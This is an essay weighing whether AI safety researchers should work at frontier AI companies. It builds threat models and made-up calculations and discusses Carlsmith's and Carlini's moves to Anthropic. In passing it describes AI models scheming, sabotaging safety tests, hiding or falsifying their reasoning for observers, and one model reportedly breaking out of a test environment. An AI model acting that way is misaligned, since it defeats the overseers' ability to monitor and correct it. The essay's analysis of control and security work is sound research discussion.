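# Should AI safety researchers work at frontier AI companies? Arguments from a specific threat and from general presence

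## The question and the two arguments for joining a frontier developer

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies employ safety staff to reduce the risk of severe harm from AI through research, security, testing or company policy. Some safety staff think that risk is very large. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was taking a job at Anthropic even though he put the probability that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and counted Anthropic among the possible causes. Other people with much the same fears refuse to work for any frontier developer because they expect their work to bring dangerous systems closer. The two groups disagree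 about what effect one more worried employee has.

Suppose a researcher who studies how AI systems fail has job offers from the safety team of a frontier developer, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and a nonprofit such as METR or Apollo Research, which develop tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, covers most of what she has to weigh. At the company she may get stronger models than outsiders can use, more computing power, and colleagues who know the systems from the inside. She'd also earn far more than in government, partly in shares. At the institute or the nonprofit she'd be less likely to do harm, or to drift into her colleagues' views without a good argument for them.

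### The terms of the decision

A threat model describes how a harm would happen, including who or what would cause it, the steps involved, and where someone could stop it. In one threat model, a criminal group steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), removes its safeguards and uses it to plan an attack. Researchers work with several threat models at once. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, from the careers hub 80,000 Hours, lists loss of control, extreme power concentration and catastrophic misuse as separate problems, and a person could spend a career on only one of them. Most accounts of loss of control begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

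The counterfactual is what would happen if the researcher didn't join: the company would hire somebody else or leave the post empty, and she would do something else with her time. The effect of her choice is the difference between that outcome and what would happen if she joined, which may be much smaller than the value of her work at the company. Marginal value is the difference one more person makes, as opposed to the value of the whole team. A security team of fifty could be indispensable even if a fifty-first member would add almost nothing.

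Acceleration means bringing more capable AI forward in time, which leaves less time to make it safe. Capability restraint is the slowing or halting of that development, by agreement or by law. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, explains restraint with a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Better safety techniques widen the range, and better risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the range lie. Restraint stops the frontier from moving until the range has caught up. (Carlsmith's use of the term is a little broader than the one here, since he also counts a single company's decision to slow down on its own.)

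### The specific argument

Someone who makes the specific argument for joining starts from a threat and works towards a job:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe by a particular route.
2. A particular task, done well, makes that route less likely or less harmful.
3. People can do the task only inside a frontier developer, or can do it much better there.
4. If this person takes the job, the task goes better than it would without her, and the gain outweighs both the harm her work does and the good she would have done elsewhere.

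Therefore she should take the job.

In information security, for example, the threat is the theft of a powerful model, and the task is to harden the systems that store and run it. Outsiders can advise on those systems but can't rebuild them, so the work has to be done inside the company. 80,000 Hours reports that safety and security posts can be very hard to fill, which suggests that if a security engineer turned down the job, the company might hire someone noticeably worse or no one at all. Its staff also guess that securing powerful systems does good regardless of how responsible the company is overall. If they're right, the argument works even if the engineer doesn't admire her employer.

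Whether the task belongs inside a company is an empirical question, and the answer can change. In November 2026, Rodriguez noted in *It's still up to us in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI had started to let independent evaluators see what they are doing and test their models. If an evaluator at a nonprofit gets the same access as an employee, there is much less reason to think a testing job belongs inside the company. The argument for a security engineer to join still holds, because permission to test a model does not include permission to run the company's servers.

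### The general argument

The general argument starts from the person instead:

1. What a developer does about safety depends partly on what its employees believe and care about.
2. If a person concerned about catastrophic risk joins, the workforce becomes more concerned than it would otherwise have been.
3. A developer with a more concerned workforce makes safer decisions, and the benefit outweighs whatever her work adds to the danger.

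Therefore she should take a job there, whatever the job is.

An example here might be an engineer who joins a team that makes training runs cheaper. She won't do any safety work, but she expects to speak up in meetings, talk to colleagues over lunch, and fill a job that would otherwise have gone to a less worried engineer.

The premises of the general argument would still hold if she were a recruiter or an accountant. The security engineer's argument would not survive that change, because a recruiter doesn't harden servers. Only the specific argument depends on what the person will do at work. After a year, the security engineer can check whether the weights are harder to steal, and if the company has moved her to another project, she knows that her reason for being there is gone. The engineer who joined on general grounds has no such test. She would have to judge whether the company's decisions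 had become safer and whether she had anything to do with it, while working among people who mostly think well of the company.

The general argument could still be true even though it is vague. A person can also hold both arguments, since a safety researcher with a well-defined task is one more concerned employee.

Some reasons for joining belong to neither argument. 80,000 Hours rates frontier developers among the best places to gain career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials that help in later jobs. Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic even if he didn't stay. These benefits are real, but they postpone the question, because the person still has to decide what to do with the skills and where.

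### What it means to depend on a threat model

The case for taking a job depends on a threat model if changing the assumed route to harm can reverse the conclusion, even when the job and the company stay the same. For example, Anthropic hired Carlsmith to help write Claude's model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). He then raised the objection that his own job may not be very important, because most of the existential risk from misalignment may come from AI systems that disobey their specification, and a better specification does little about those systems.

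Carlsmith distinguished two versions of this objection. In the first, writing a specification that forbids killing or disempowering humanity is easy, since a single blunt rule would do, but building a system that obeys any rule is hard. In the second, writing the specification is also hard, because a very capable system pursuing its instructions hard may satisfy the wording in a way nobody meant, but developers are on course to fail to make systems obey before that problem comes up. He found the first version more convincing, gave some weight to both, and took the job anyway because he thought it was worth trying.

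A made-up example shows where the reversal happens. Let *w* be the share of the risk that comes from AI systems faithfully following a bad specification, and let the rest come from systems that disobey. Suppose the specification job would remove 1/1000 of the risk from bad specifications, and a rival job at a nonprofit, testing models for disobedience, would remove 1/2000 of the risk from disobedience. If neither job affects the other kind of risk, the specification job removes *w*/1000 of the total risk and the testing job removes (1 − *w*)/2000.

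| Share of risk from bad specifications (*w*) | Removed by the specification job | Removed by the testing job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

The two jobs are equally good when *w* is one third. The researcher should choose the nonprofit if *w* is lower and the company if it is higher. Real cases are less clear-cut, because nobody knows *w* and the routes overlap. But two people with the same offers and the same opinion of Anthropic can reasonably make opposite choices if they estimate *w* differently.

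A job that helps against one threat can also make another worse. Suppose an employee on a company's policy team works towards an international halt on the most capable AI. If the danger is loss of control, a halt gives safety researchers more time. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports serious effort in this direction, but he worries that many international schemes would concentrate power and centralise AI development. He thinks it is unclear whether certain kinds of restraint help or hurt when the danger is a small group using AI to take control, so the employee could make that danger worse even by doing the job well.

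I doubt that the general argument avoids all this, even though none of its premises mentions a route to harm. "Safer decisions" has to mean safer against some particular threat, and employees who worry a lot about misaligned systems may pay no attention to who controls the obedient ones.

### The standard advice

The 80,000 Hours review is the closest thing to standard advice on this choice. The organisation published it in June 2023 after what it then called a medium-depth investigation, with two surveys of people it considered knowledgeable. In one survey, it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and their views varied. In May 2024 the staff decided to update the review. They cross-posted the new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, to the Effective Altruism Forum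 and explained there that events since the original had made them more concerned about working for these companies.

The substantially rewritten review came out in August 2024. It draws on three surveys, and the staff now call the investigation in-depth. Both editions give the same verdict, "it's complicated".

The advice under that verdict did change. In 2023 the staff wrote that many roles had high potential to reduce risk; in 2024 they wrote "some". They dropped the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards from their list of advantages, and added a warning against joining mainly to change a company's culture. They also drew a firmer line between kinds of job. On one side are roles aimed directly at catastrophic risk:

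- technical safety research and engineering
- some governance research and advocacy
- the design of company policies for releasing models safely
- information security

80,000 Hours thinks a person can reduce risk in these roles even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. This is, in outline, the specific argument. The large majority of jobs, from scaling up models to sales and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. 80,000 Hours advises against taking those jobs unless the applicant trusts the company enough to feel very good about its success. This exception assumes the company is already good, so it differs from the general argument, which depends on the newcomer making the company better.

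The surveys behind the verdict collected opinions from people whom 80,000 Hours chose. This is a reasonable way to map a disagreement, but it doesn't measure what safety staff have achieved. The review also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection doesn't seem to have made 80,000 Hours much more favorable to these companies, since its staff tell readers to avoid most jobs there.

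The August 2024 edition of the review still appears to be current. The staff have made small edits since, including references to events in 2025, but none of the posts from 24 September to 30 November 2026 in the newsletter archive, 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), announces a new edition. Their newer writing is much more urgent. In the review, transformative AI might arrive "in the next few decades". Rodriguez addresses readers who think superintelligence may be a year or two away, and warns that a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months if AI research speeds up as sharply as some experts expect. On 22 October Rob Wiblin, her colleague at 80,000 Hours, applied the specific argument to a new threat, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). He told staff at AI companies to ask whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay it or to keep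 it from going wrong, and to move immediately if it isn't.

The shorter horizon also weakens the 80,000 Hours review's advice that career capital can matter more than direct impact early in a career. That advice assumes people have years to use the capital. A researcher who accepts Rodriguez's dates doesn't, so she should choose among her three offers mostly by what she would do in each job.

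## How a case for a particular job is built

To compare her three offers, the researcher can use the specific argument to estimate how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if she took the company job. Suppose the company wants her to build a monitor for its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The job and the numbers in this example are made up.

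### From a threat to a job

A researcher has to describe the threat in enough detail to see where someone could interrupt it. For example, a misaligned agent with access to the company's servers might sabotage the safety tests of the next model without anyone noticing. To do this, the agent would have to take a series of actions, such as editing files it has no reason to touch. A monitor that checks each action before the computer carries it out could block the suspicious ones. If the researcher wrote down only "loss of control", she couldn't tell whether a monitor would help more than a better training method or a new law.

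Then she asks whether she could reach that point from outside. An employee may have unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, a say in how the company trains its models, and confidential information that an outsider lacks. She could build a prototype of the monitor at a nonprofit and test it on agents that anyone can pay to use. But only staff can connect it to the company's own agents, and only staff know what those agents normally do. She needs to know that to keep the monitor from raising constant false alarms. So perhaps half of the task has to be done at the company.

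Even if she can reach the agents, the people in charge of them have to switch the monitor on, and they may not want to, since it will slow their work down. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a frontier lab's safety team, compares how work gets adopted from outside and inside a lab. When the work comes from outside, the people who build the system have to read it, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then use it. Inside, someone in the researcher's management line has the job of convincing them. That route is shorter, though according to the post it doesn't always work. Before accepting, she should find out who decides whether the monitor runs, and whether that person has ever slowed anything down because her team asked.

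She also has to compare herself with the person the company would hire if she said no. The 80,000 Hours review found that safety posts can be very hard to fill, while *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that many more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can take. These findings can both be true, because even with many applicants, the company's second choice may still be much worse than its first. The difference she makes depends on how much worse, and on what the person she displaces does instead. If he takes the nonprofit job she turned down, they have only swapped jobs, and any gain comes from each of them doing the one that suits them better.

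The last step is to subtract the harm she would do in the job and the value of the best job she would give up. To estimate the harm, Carlsmith suggests in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one can start by assuming that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. If the institution does more harm than good, this effect is a net harm, and her own work has to do enough good in another direction to make up for it.

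### The gain as a product

Before the subtractions, the gain is a product of four numbers:

gain = *R* × *s* × *a* × *d*

- *R* is the risk of catastrophe arising through this developer.
- *s* is the share of that risk the task could remove.
- *a* is the chance that the company adopts the work.
- *d* is the difference from the next hire, as a fraction of what the work achieves. If the next person would do half as well, *d* is 50%.

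Suppose the researcher puts *R* at 2%, *s* at 1%, *a* at 30% and *d* at 50%. The gain is 2% × 1% × 30% × 50% = 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving 240,000 lives, so she shouldn't dismiss the job because the probability looks small. But the 240,000 figure alone isn't a reason to take the job, because the same eight billion people are at stake in her outside offers.

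| Case | *R* | *s* | *a* | *d* | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first estimate | 2% | 1% | 30% | 50% | 0.003 |
| The task does not touch the true threat | 2% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| The company will probably ignore the work | 2% | 1% | 3% | 50% | 0.0003 |

If the true threat is a few executives using obedient agents to seize power, a monitor that catches disobedient agents removes none of it. Her skill, her access and her influence can't rescue a product that contains a zero. (If she merely suspects that she has the wrong threat, and gives that a 50% chance, the gain halves.)

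Suppose the company job does 0.0005 percentage points of harm and the nonprofit job would have removed 0.001. On her first estimate, joining the company is better than taking the nonprofit job by 0.0015 percentage points. With a 3% chance of adoption, it is worse by 0.0012, even though the threat, the monitor and her ability are the same.

*R* covers only one developer, which is too narrow for work that the company publishes. If three other developers might copy the monitor, she should calculate the product for each, with a separate chance of adoption, and add the results.

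All four numbers are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each is three times too high, the true gain is 81 times smaller than she thinks. So I wouldn't trust the formula to rank two jobs that come out close together. It is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on, so she can check it before she takes the job. Adoption is often the easiest to check, because she can ask former members of the team what happened to their work.

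### Carlsmith and the model specification

Carlsmith published enough of his reasoning to try the method on a real decision. His objection to his own job, that most misalignment risk comes from disobedient models, concerns *s*. If a rule against takeover is easy to write, the specification job removes almost none of the misalignment risk, and *d* is also close to zero because anybody could write the rule. If the rule is hard to write, the job removes some risk, but only if developers also learn to make models obey. Someone who thinks developers have a one in ten chance of learning this has to cut *s* to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

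He gave six reasons for going anyway. They don't all concern the same threat:

| Carlsmith's reason | Threat it rests on |
|---|---|
| A model that obeys its specification could still cause a catastrophe | Misalignment |
| Many cases lie between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience, and they may affect the risk of an AI takeover | Misalignment |
| The content of a specification interacts with the effort to make models obey it | Misalignment |
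| Specifications, and policies such as publishing them, affect other long-term risks | Threats such as misuse by people seeking power |
| Specifications may matter in high-stakes ways he doesn't yet foresee | None named |
| He is especially well placed to contribute | None (this is about the next hire) |

The best of the three replies on misalignment seems to me to be that the content of a specification and the model's obedience to it aren't separate problems. If a well-written specification makes a model easier to train to obey, the job also reduces the risk from disobedient models. Carlsmith expects such interactions, but he doesn't show how large they are.

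His point about people seeking power would hold even if the objection were completely right about misalignment. A person who wants to use AI to take over a country needs a model that follows instructions. A specification that forbids helping such a person is most useful when models follow their specifications closely, which is when the misalignment objection is weakest. Somebody who worries mainly about this threat could accept the whole objection and still want the job.

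The argument that a job might matter in unforeseen ways is much weaker. One reader commented on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that an argument of this kind "rules in a bunch of random, currently unexplored projects". The reader is right, because making the argument means giving *s* in the formula a positive value without naming a threat, and one could do that for almost any job.

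The chance of adoption turned out to be very high. Carlsmith was due to start in mid-November 2025, and on 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with him as one of two lead authors. By its own account, the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and in reinforcement learning, where training rewards answers that score well. Few newcomers can expect a company to use their work so directly.

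How much the text changes the model is less clear. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement, which its staff shared as *Claude’s new constitution*, that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the text. In *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, an author at OpenAI describes prompting ChatGPT and Claude in a lecture and getting answers that were more similar than different, although the two companies publish quite different documents. Everyday prompts are a weak test, since the constitution is supposed to matter most in rare, high-stakes cases. The published constitution also applied to Anthropic's mainline production models and not necessarily to every model the company uses internally, so it may not cover all of *R*.

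It is even harder to estimate how Carlsmith's work differs from what the next hire would have done. The new constitution kept almost all of an earlier text known as the "soul document" and more than doubled its length, so Anthropic would surely have had some constitution without him. He contributed to the revisions, but a reader can't tell which of them are his. People outside Anthropic had a smaller part. *What Even Is This Timeline* says that commenting in public was the most a non-employee could do. That is a little too modest, because Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers for their contributions, but reviewers can only suggest changes to the text, while a lead author gets to write it. The writing also isn't finished. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls the document at best a second draft and expects Anthropic to need to change it. If Carlsmith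 no longer took part in the revisions, his influence would fade with each new version.

The public case is least detailed on the job's costs and the alternatives to it. Carlsmith discusses several costs, including limits on his public speech and the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, but doesn't estimate how large any of them are. He also says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that he won't explain his thinking on this. Another reader suggested that he work as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty on advanced AI. Without his own comparison with other work, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the specification job is worth doing, but not that he was right to choose it.

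### Carlini's three options

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or misuse machine learning models, was much more open about his alternatives. After seven years at Google, the last of them at Google DeepMind, Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, explained why he was joining Anthropic for a year. He could instead have founded a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders and a good part of the logistics, and he briefly considered a university post. He gave three reasons for his choice:

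- At a company that trains large models, he could influence their design before release.
- He is better at doing technical work himself than at advising others, which is much of the job at a nonprofit or a university.
- He could leave Anthropic after two months without hurting anyone else, whereas a nonprofit or a professorship would need two or three years to be worth the donors' money and other people's time.

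The reason about design is the specific argument, including its claim about inside access. The reason about technical work is about what he would add in each place. The formula has no term for reversibility, but it should. When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81, a few months of direct experience are worth a lot, and he can get that experience without a long commitment if he is able to quit the job. Carlsmith reasoned similarly when he called Anthropic plausible enough that it was worth getting more direct data.

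Carlini's move also suggests that a researcher inside a frontier developer can lack the authority to do the work. He left DeepMind because he thought its leadership had made it too difficult to publish security research. He then spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers, before he believed that they would let him do the work. He admits that he got special treatment and doesn't know whether someone else would get the same assurances. A less famous researcher should therefore use a lower *a* than his, even for the same job. In his account, Carlini doesn't discuss whom Anthropic would have hired in his place.

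A year later he had a chance to use the influence he had joined for. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* describes how Carlini started testing a new model, Mythos, after Anthropic made it available for internal review in February 2026. Mythos scored close to 100% on the existing tests of hacking skill, so they were of little use. Anthropic instead had it look for unknown flaws in fully patched software, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Carlini had never found a bug in Linux, an operating system that runs on billions of devices, but now he found many. In March he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*.

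In April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It is hard to say how much Carlini influenced the decision. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* links it to the model's hacking skill and to incidents such as Mythos breaking out of a test environment and emailing the safety researcher Sam Bowman. Other people had also raised the alarm, and Anthropic might well have held the model back without Carlini. But he could not have written his note in March as a professor, because he would not have had access to the model.

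Carlini had prepared for a somewhat different threat. His earlier research was mostly about people tricking AI systems into mistakes, but Mythos made him worry about people using AI systems to break into other computer systems. This gives a little support to Carlsmith's hunch about unforeseen uses, though it is only one case, and people remember it because it turned out to matter. Carlini also stayed longer than the year he had planned. In June 2026 Anthropic sent him to Washington to explain the safeguards on the version of Mythos it had released by then.

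### What outsiders can do now

The claim that safety research needs inside access is older than either man's move. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives it as a major reason for the company's existence:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow.
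- If large models are dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models.

Anthropic admits the price, which is that research done for the sake of safety may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

These reasons show that somebody has to study large models, but not that this person must be an employee of a frontier company. Anyone can now pay to use models far stronger than the ones Anthropic had in 2023, so the case for being an employee depends mostly on the gap between what companies release and what they keep to themselves.

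That gap seems to be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are arguing over whether to keep future models internal permanently. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also describes an unreleased model. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos. On a broader index of ability it was only 1.5 points ahead, roughly a month of progress. Zvi could only guess why Anthropic hadn't released the model, but an employee on the right team would know.

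With Mythos, the gap between staff and public access was about four months. Staff had the model in February. In April, about 50 organisations got it because they build or maintain critical software. That selection helps people who fix bugs more than people who study misalignment. In June, the public got Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Futurism reported that these safeguards quickly frustrated AI researchers, and Anthropic loosened its policy within days. So even after a release, an outsider may not be studying quite the same system as an employee.

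Outsiders have nevertheless done a good deal with less. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that most promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the frontier labs, which took them up later. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered the post's latest example, AI control, which is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. The monitor in the made-up job is part of this programme. Computing power is a weaker reason to join a lab than it looks, at least for small studies. One commenter on the post says that a lab's infrastructure allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more annoying to run.

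Unlike paid access, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, or deliberately make it misaligned to test whether their monitor catches it. But as Anthropic said in 2023, large models differ in kind from smaller ones, so a monitor that works on a weaker open model may fail on a frontier company's best model.

Researchers can sometimes find a serious flaw using only a released model. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found ways around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon's chief executive called officials including the Treasury Secretary, that the administration then banned foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone. Independent researchers later concluded that Amazon hadn't gotten the model to write the code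 for an attack. No internal memo is known to have led to such an abrupt shutdown. But a nonprofit researcher with the same finding couldn't count on reaching the Treasury Secretary.

Access agreements could close more of the gap. An executive order that President Trump signed in early June asks companies to give the government their models 30 days before public release. This would help our researcher if she joined a government institute with that access, but only for models that the company means to release. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit could also see models that stay internal, if the companies gave them enough access. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for observers. Studying that behavior in those models requires access to them, but an evaluator working on site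 could do it as well as an employee.

Training decisions are different. Even if an outside evaluator proved that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, the company would decide whether to drop the method. A researcher who wants a say in that decision has to join the right team at the company, because employees on other teams may have no more say than the evaluator.

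## How the answer changes with the threat

Only a company's own staff can change how it trains its models, but some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe don't depend on training. People who argue about joining frontier developers have at least seven threats in mind. The threats overlap, and a person can believe in all of them, but the people who could prevent each one work in different places.

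### Misaligned systems inside the company

Staff at a frontier developer use its most advanced models for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In that time a model may do work such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls privileged tasks. A misaligned model doing this work could sabotage safety tests or pass its own aims on to its successor. It might also hide what it was doing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals scheming.

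People can limit what such a model can access, monitor what it does and shut it down when it misbehaves, but only on the company's servers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists what governments and the public can't reliably find out about internal use: which systems a company runs, what those systems can do, how staff use them, whether staff follow the safety rules, and what worrying behavior they have seen. Outsiders can't monitor a model they don't know exists, so the specific argument for joining is strongest here.

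New laws may weaken it a little. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A year later, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which require companies to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. Someone at a regulator has to read those reports and recognise evasive ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies publish only summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. If they did, the researcher with three offers could do part of this work from the government institute, though she would still rely on employees to notice problems and describe them honestly.

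A deeper objection to containment is that a sufficiently capable system could evade any restriction people put on it. Abbey Chaver calls this objection reasonable in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a survey of security problems she wrote at Coefficient Giving. She also thinks security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. Containment is therefore useful only if there is a period when models can do great harm but people can still contain them. If that period lasts six months, a monitor that takes a year to build won't help.

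### Theft of model weights

A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer knowing. Work to prevent theft has to happen wherever the weights are kept, and with the employees and suppliers who can access them.

People outside the frontier companies have done much of the thinking about how to secure them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a blueprint by researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, that lists 38 ways to attack and sets out five levels of security. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs at best. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the company a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for level 5. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier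 developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. This was a personal estimate, and the companies may have improved since, but it suggests that their defences fell well short of what outsiders had already described.

Closing that gap is mostly a job for employees. In Chaver's account, a policy group defines the problem, a technical group makes the proposal usable, and companies adopt it. RAND's work completed all three steps, since the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now refer to it. But Chaver finds few outside groups doing the technical step, and she calls security work at a frontier developer the most direct way to help. She estimates that about 120 people have made significant progress on the five problems on her shortlist, which include theft and the control of rogue AI, and that their work is equivalent to perhaps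 40 to 60 full-time jobs. In a field that small, one good engineer could make a noticeable difference.

The earlier guess by 80,000 Hours, that securing models does good no matter how responsible the company is, holds up well for this threat. If thieves copy a careless developer's weights, there may soon be several careless developers instead of one.

The main doubt is whether thieves need the weights. RAND has extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. A company can guard weights in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain. A rival state with enough computing power could use stolen insights to train its own model. Securing the weights would then delay the rival, and the value of the engineer's work would depend on how long the delay lasted.

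Suppliers are another weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, says that unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. If that is right, they could use the model but did not necessarily get its weights. Still, better security on Anthropic's own servers might not have kept them out.

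### Misuse by customers

A customer could use a released model, without stealing anything, to help plan a biological attack or break into computer systems. The company can make the model refuse dangerous requests, check who users are before giving them access to a capability, or delay the release. If the model does help an attacker, people outside the company may still be able to prevent or limit the harm. Software maintainers repair flaws, firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, and health agencies prepare for outbreaks.

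The case for working at a frontier company holds for the first group of tasks but not the second. The two groups also depend on each other. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes how Anthropic held Mythos back and used the delay to work with partners who scanned critical infrastructure and repaired bugs. Without people outside Anthropic who could fix the software, the delay would only have postponed the problem.

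An additional person also adds more to some tasks aimed at this threat than to others. Chaver doesn't recommend AI red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), tests of hacking skill or the protection of critical infrastructure as top priorities, because they already have more money and people. She counts 150 to 200 contributors on critical infrastructure alone. Her shortlist does include systems that decide who may use which capability. A researcher worried about misuse might therefore do better to design those systems than to join a large red team.

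Any safeguard at one company works for only a limited time. 80,000 Hours warns that people can copy a model's abilities into another model that lacks the guardrails, and a rival may release something equally capable with weaker protection. If the least careful competitor is nine months behind, even a perfect safeguard gives defenders only nine months to prepare. Maintainers can repair a lot of software in that time, but building a new vaccine factory may take years, so the same safeguard may be more useful against hacking than against a biological attack.

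### Alignment that arrives too late

Some people believe that methods like today's can't make superhuman AI safe, at least not before companies build it. On this view, safety staff mostly fix faults in current products. These fixes don't carry over to much more capable systems, and they make it easier for the company to continue.

Carlsmith agrees with part of this. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he could describe was to get lucky, or to have less powerful AI systems do the missing science very quickly while human overseers struggled to check it. He thought the plan might work and was worth improving. Someone who is sure it will fail has much less reason to join.

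In a made-up example, safety researchers will complete 5,000 researcher-years of work before the first superhuman system, and nobody knows how many the problem needs. If every number from 0 to 100,000 is equally likely, they have a 5% chance of finishing in time. A new researcher who adds five years of work raises that chance by 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. But a pessimist who is sure the problem needs at least 20,000 researcher-years expects the work to fall short with or without the new researcher, so by her estimate the new researcher doesn't raise the chance of finishing in time.

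The example treats all research as interchangeable, which makes the pessimist's argument look stronger than it is. A person with a new idea could reduce the number of years needed to solve the problem. But if current methods can't work, new ideas are what's scarce, and it isn't obvious that a researcher will have more of them at a company that wants results on its next model.

Even the pessimist could do one useful thing inside a frontier company, which is to look for evidence that alignment methods are failing on the strongest models. Outsiders may be unable to test those models. She could use the evidence to try to convince governments, or the company itself, to stop development, though she wouldn't expect it to make the models safe.

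### Competition that drives development too fast

A developer may want to slow down but not do so because it expects its rivals to continue. In that case the danger comes from the race, and better safety work at one company doesn't end the race. Capability restraint would address the race directly by making every developer slow down together.

The argument for working on restraint from outside is that restraint that holds for everyone needs a law or a treaty, which frontier developers have a strong incentive to resist because it would restrain them. An employee who wants it has to work against her employer's interests, while a civil servant or campaigner doesn't. On this argument, she should work for a government, a think tank or an advocacy group.

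Some of that work is technical. According to 80,000 Hours, a pause is very hard to negotiate if the parties can't confirm what others are building. Inspectors would have to track advanced chips, check that training runs comply with the agreement, and withstand national governments' attempts to deceive them. A company can help design a verification system, but rivals are unlikely to trust one that it controls. Outsiders have already started this work. Chaver traces the idea of checking where chips are from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that promoted it publicly, to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then to a feature that the chipmaker Nvidia developed.

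In the researcher-years example, suppose a campaign for restraint doubled the time before superhuman AI and the number of safety researchers stayed the same. They would complete 10,000 years of work, and their chance of finishing would rise from 5% to 10%. A campaigner who raised the probability of that delay by 1 in 1,000 would add 1 in 20,000 to the chance of success, as much as the researcher who did five years of work. The pessimist would gain nothing from doubling the time, because she needs a delay that more than quadruples it. Her view of alignment therefore commits her to a very long halt.

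Carlsmith replies that people worried about AI shouldn't work only on restraint, because many forms of restraint are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. A very long pause might not require quick progress on that research, but he doesn't think people should rely entirely on getting one. He also argues that even someone who puts restraint first may be effective inside a company, because developers can make restraint more likely by setting an example in how they test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting suitable regulation.

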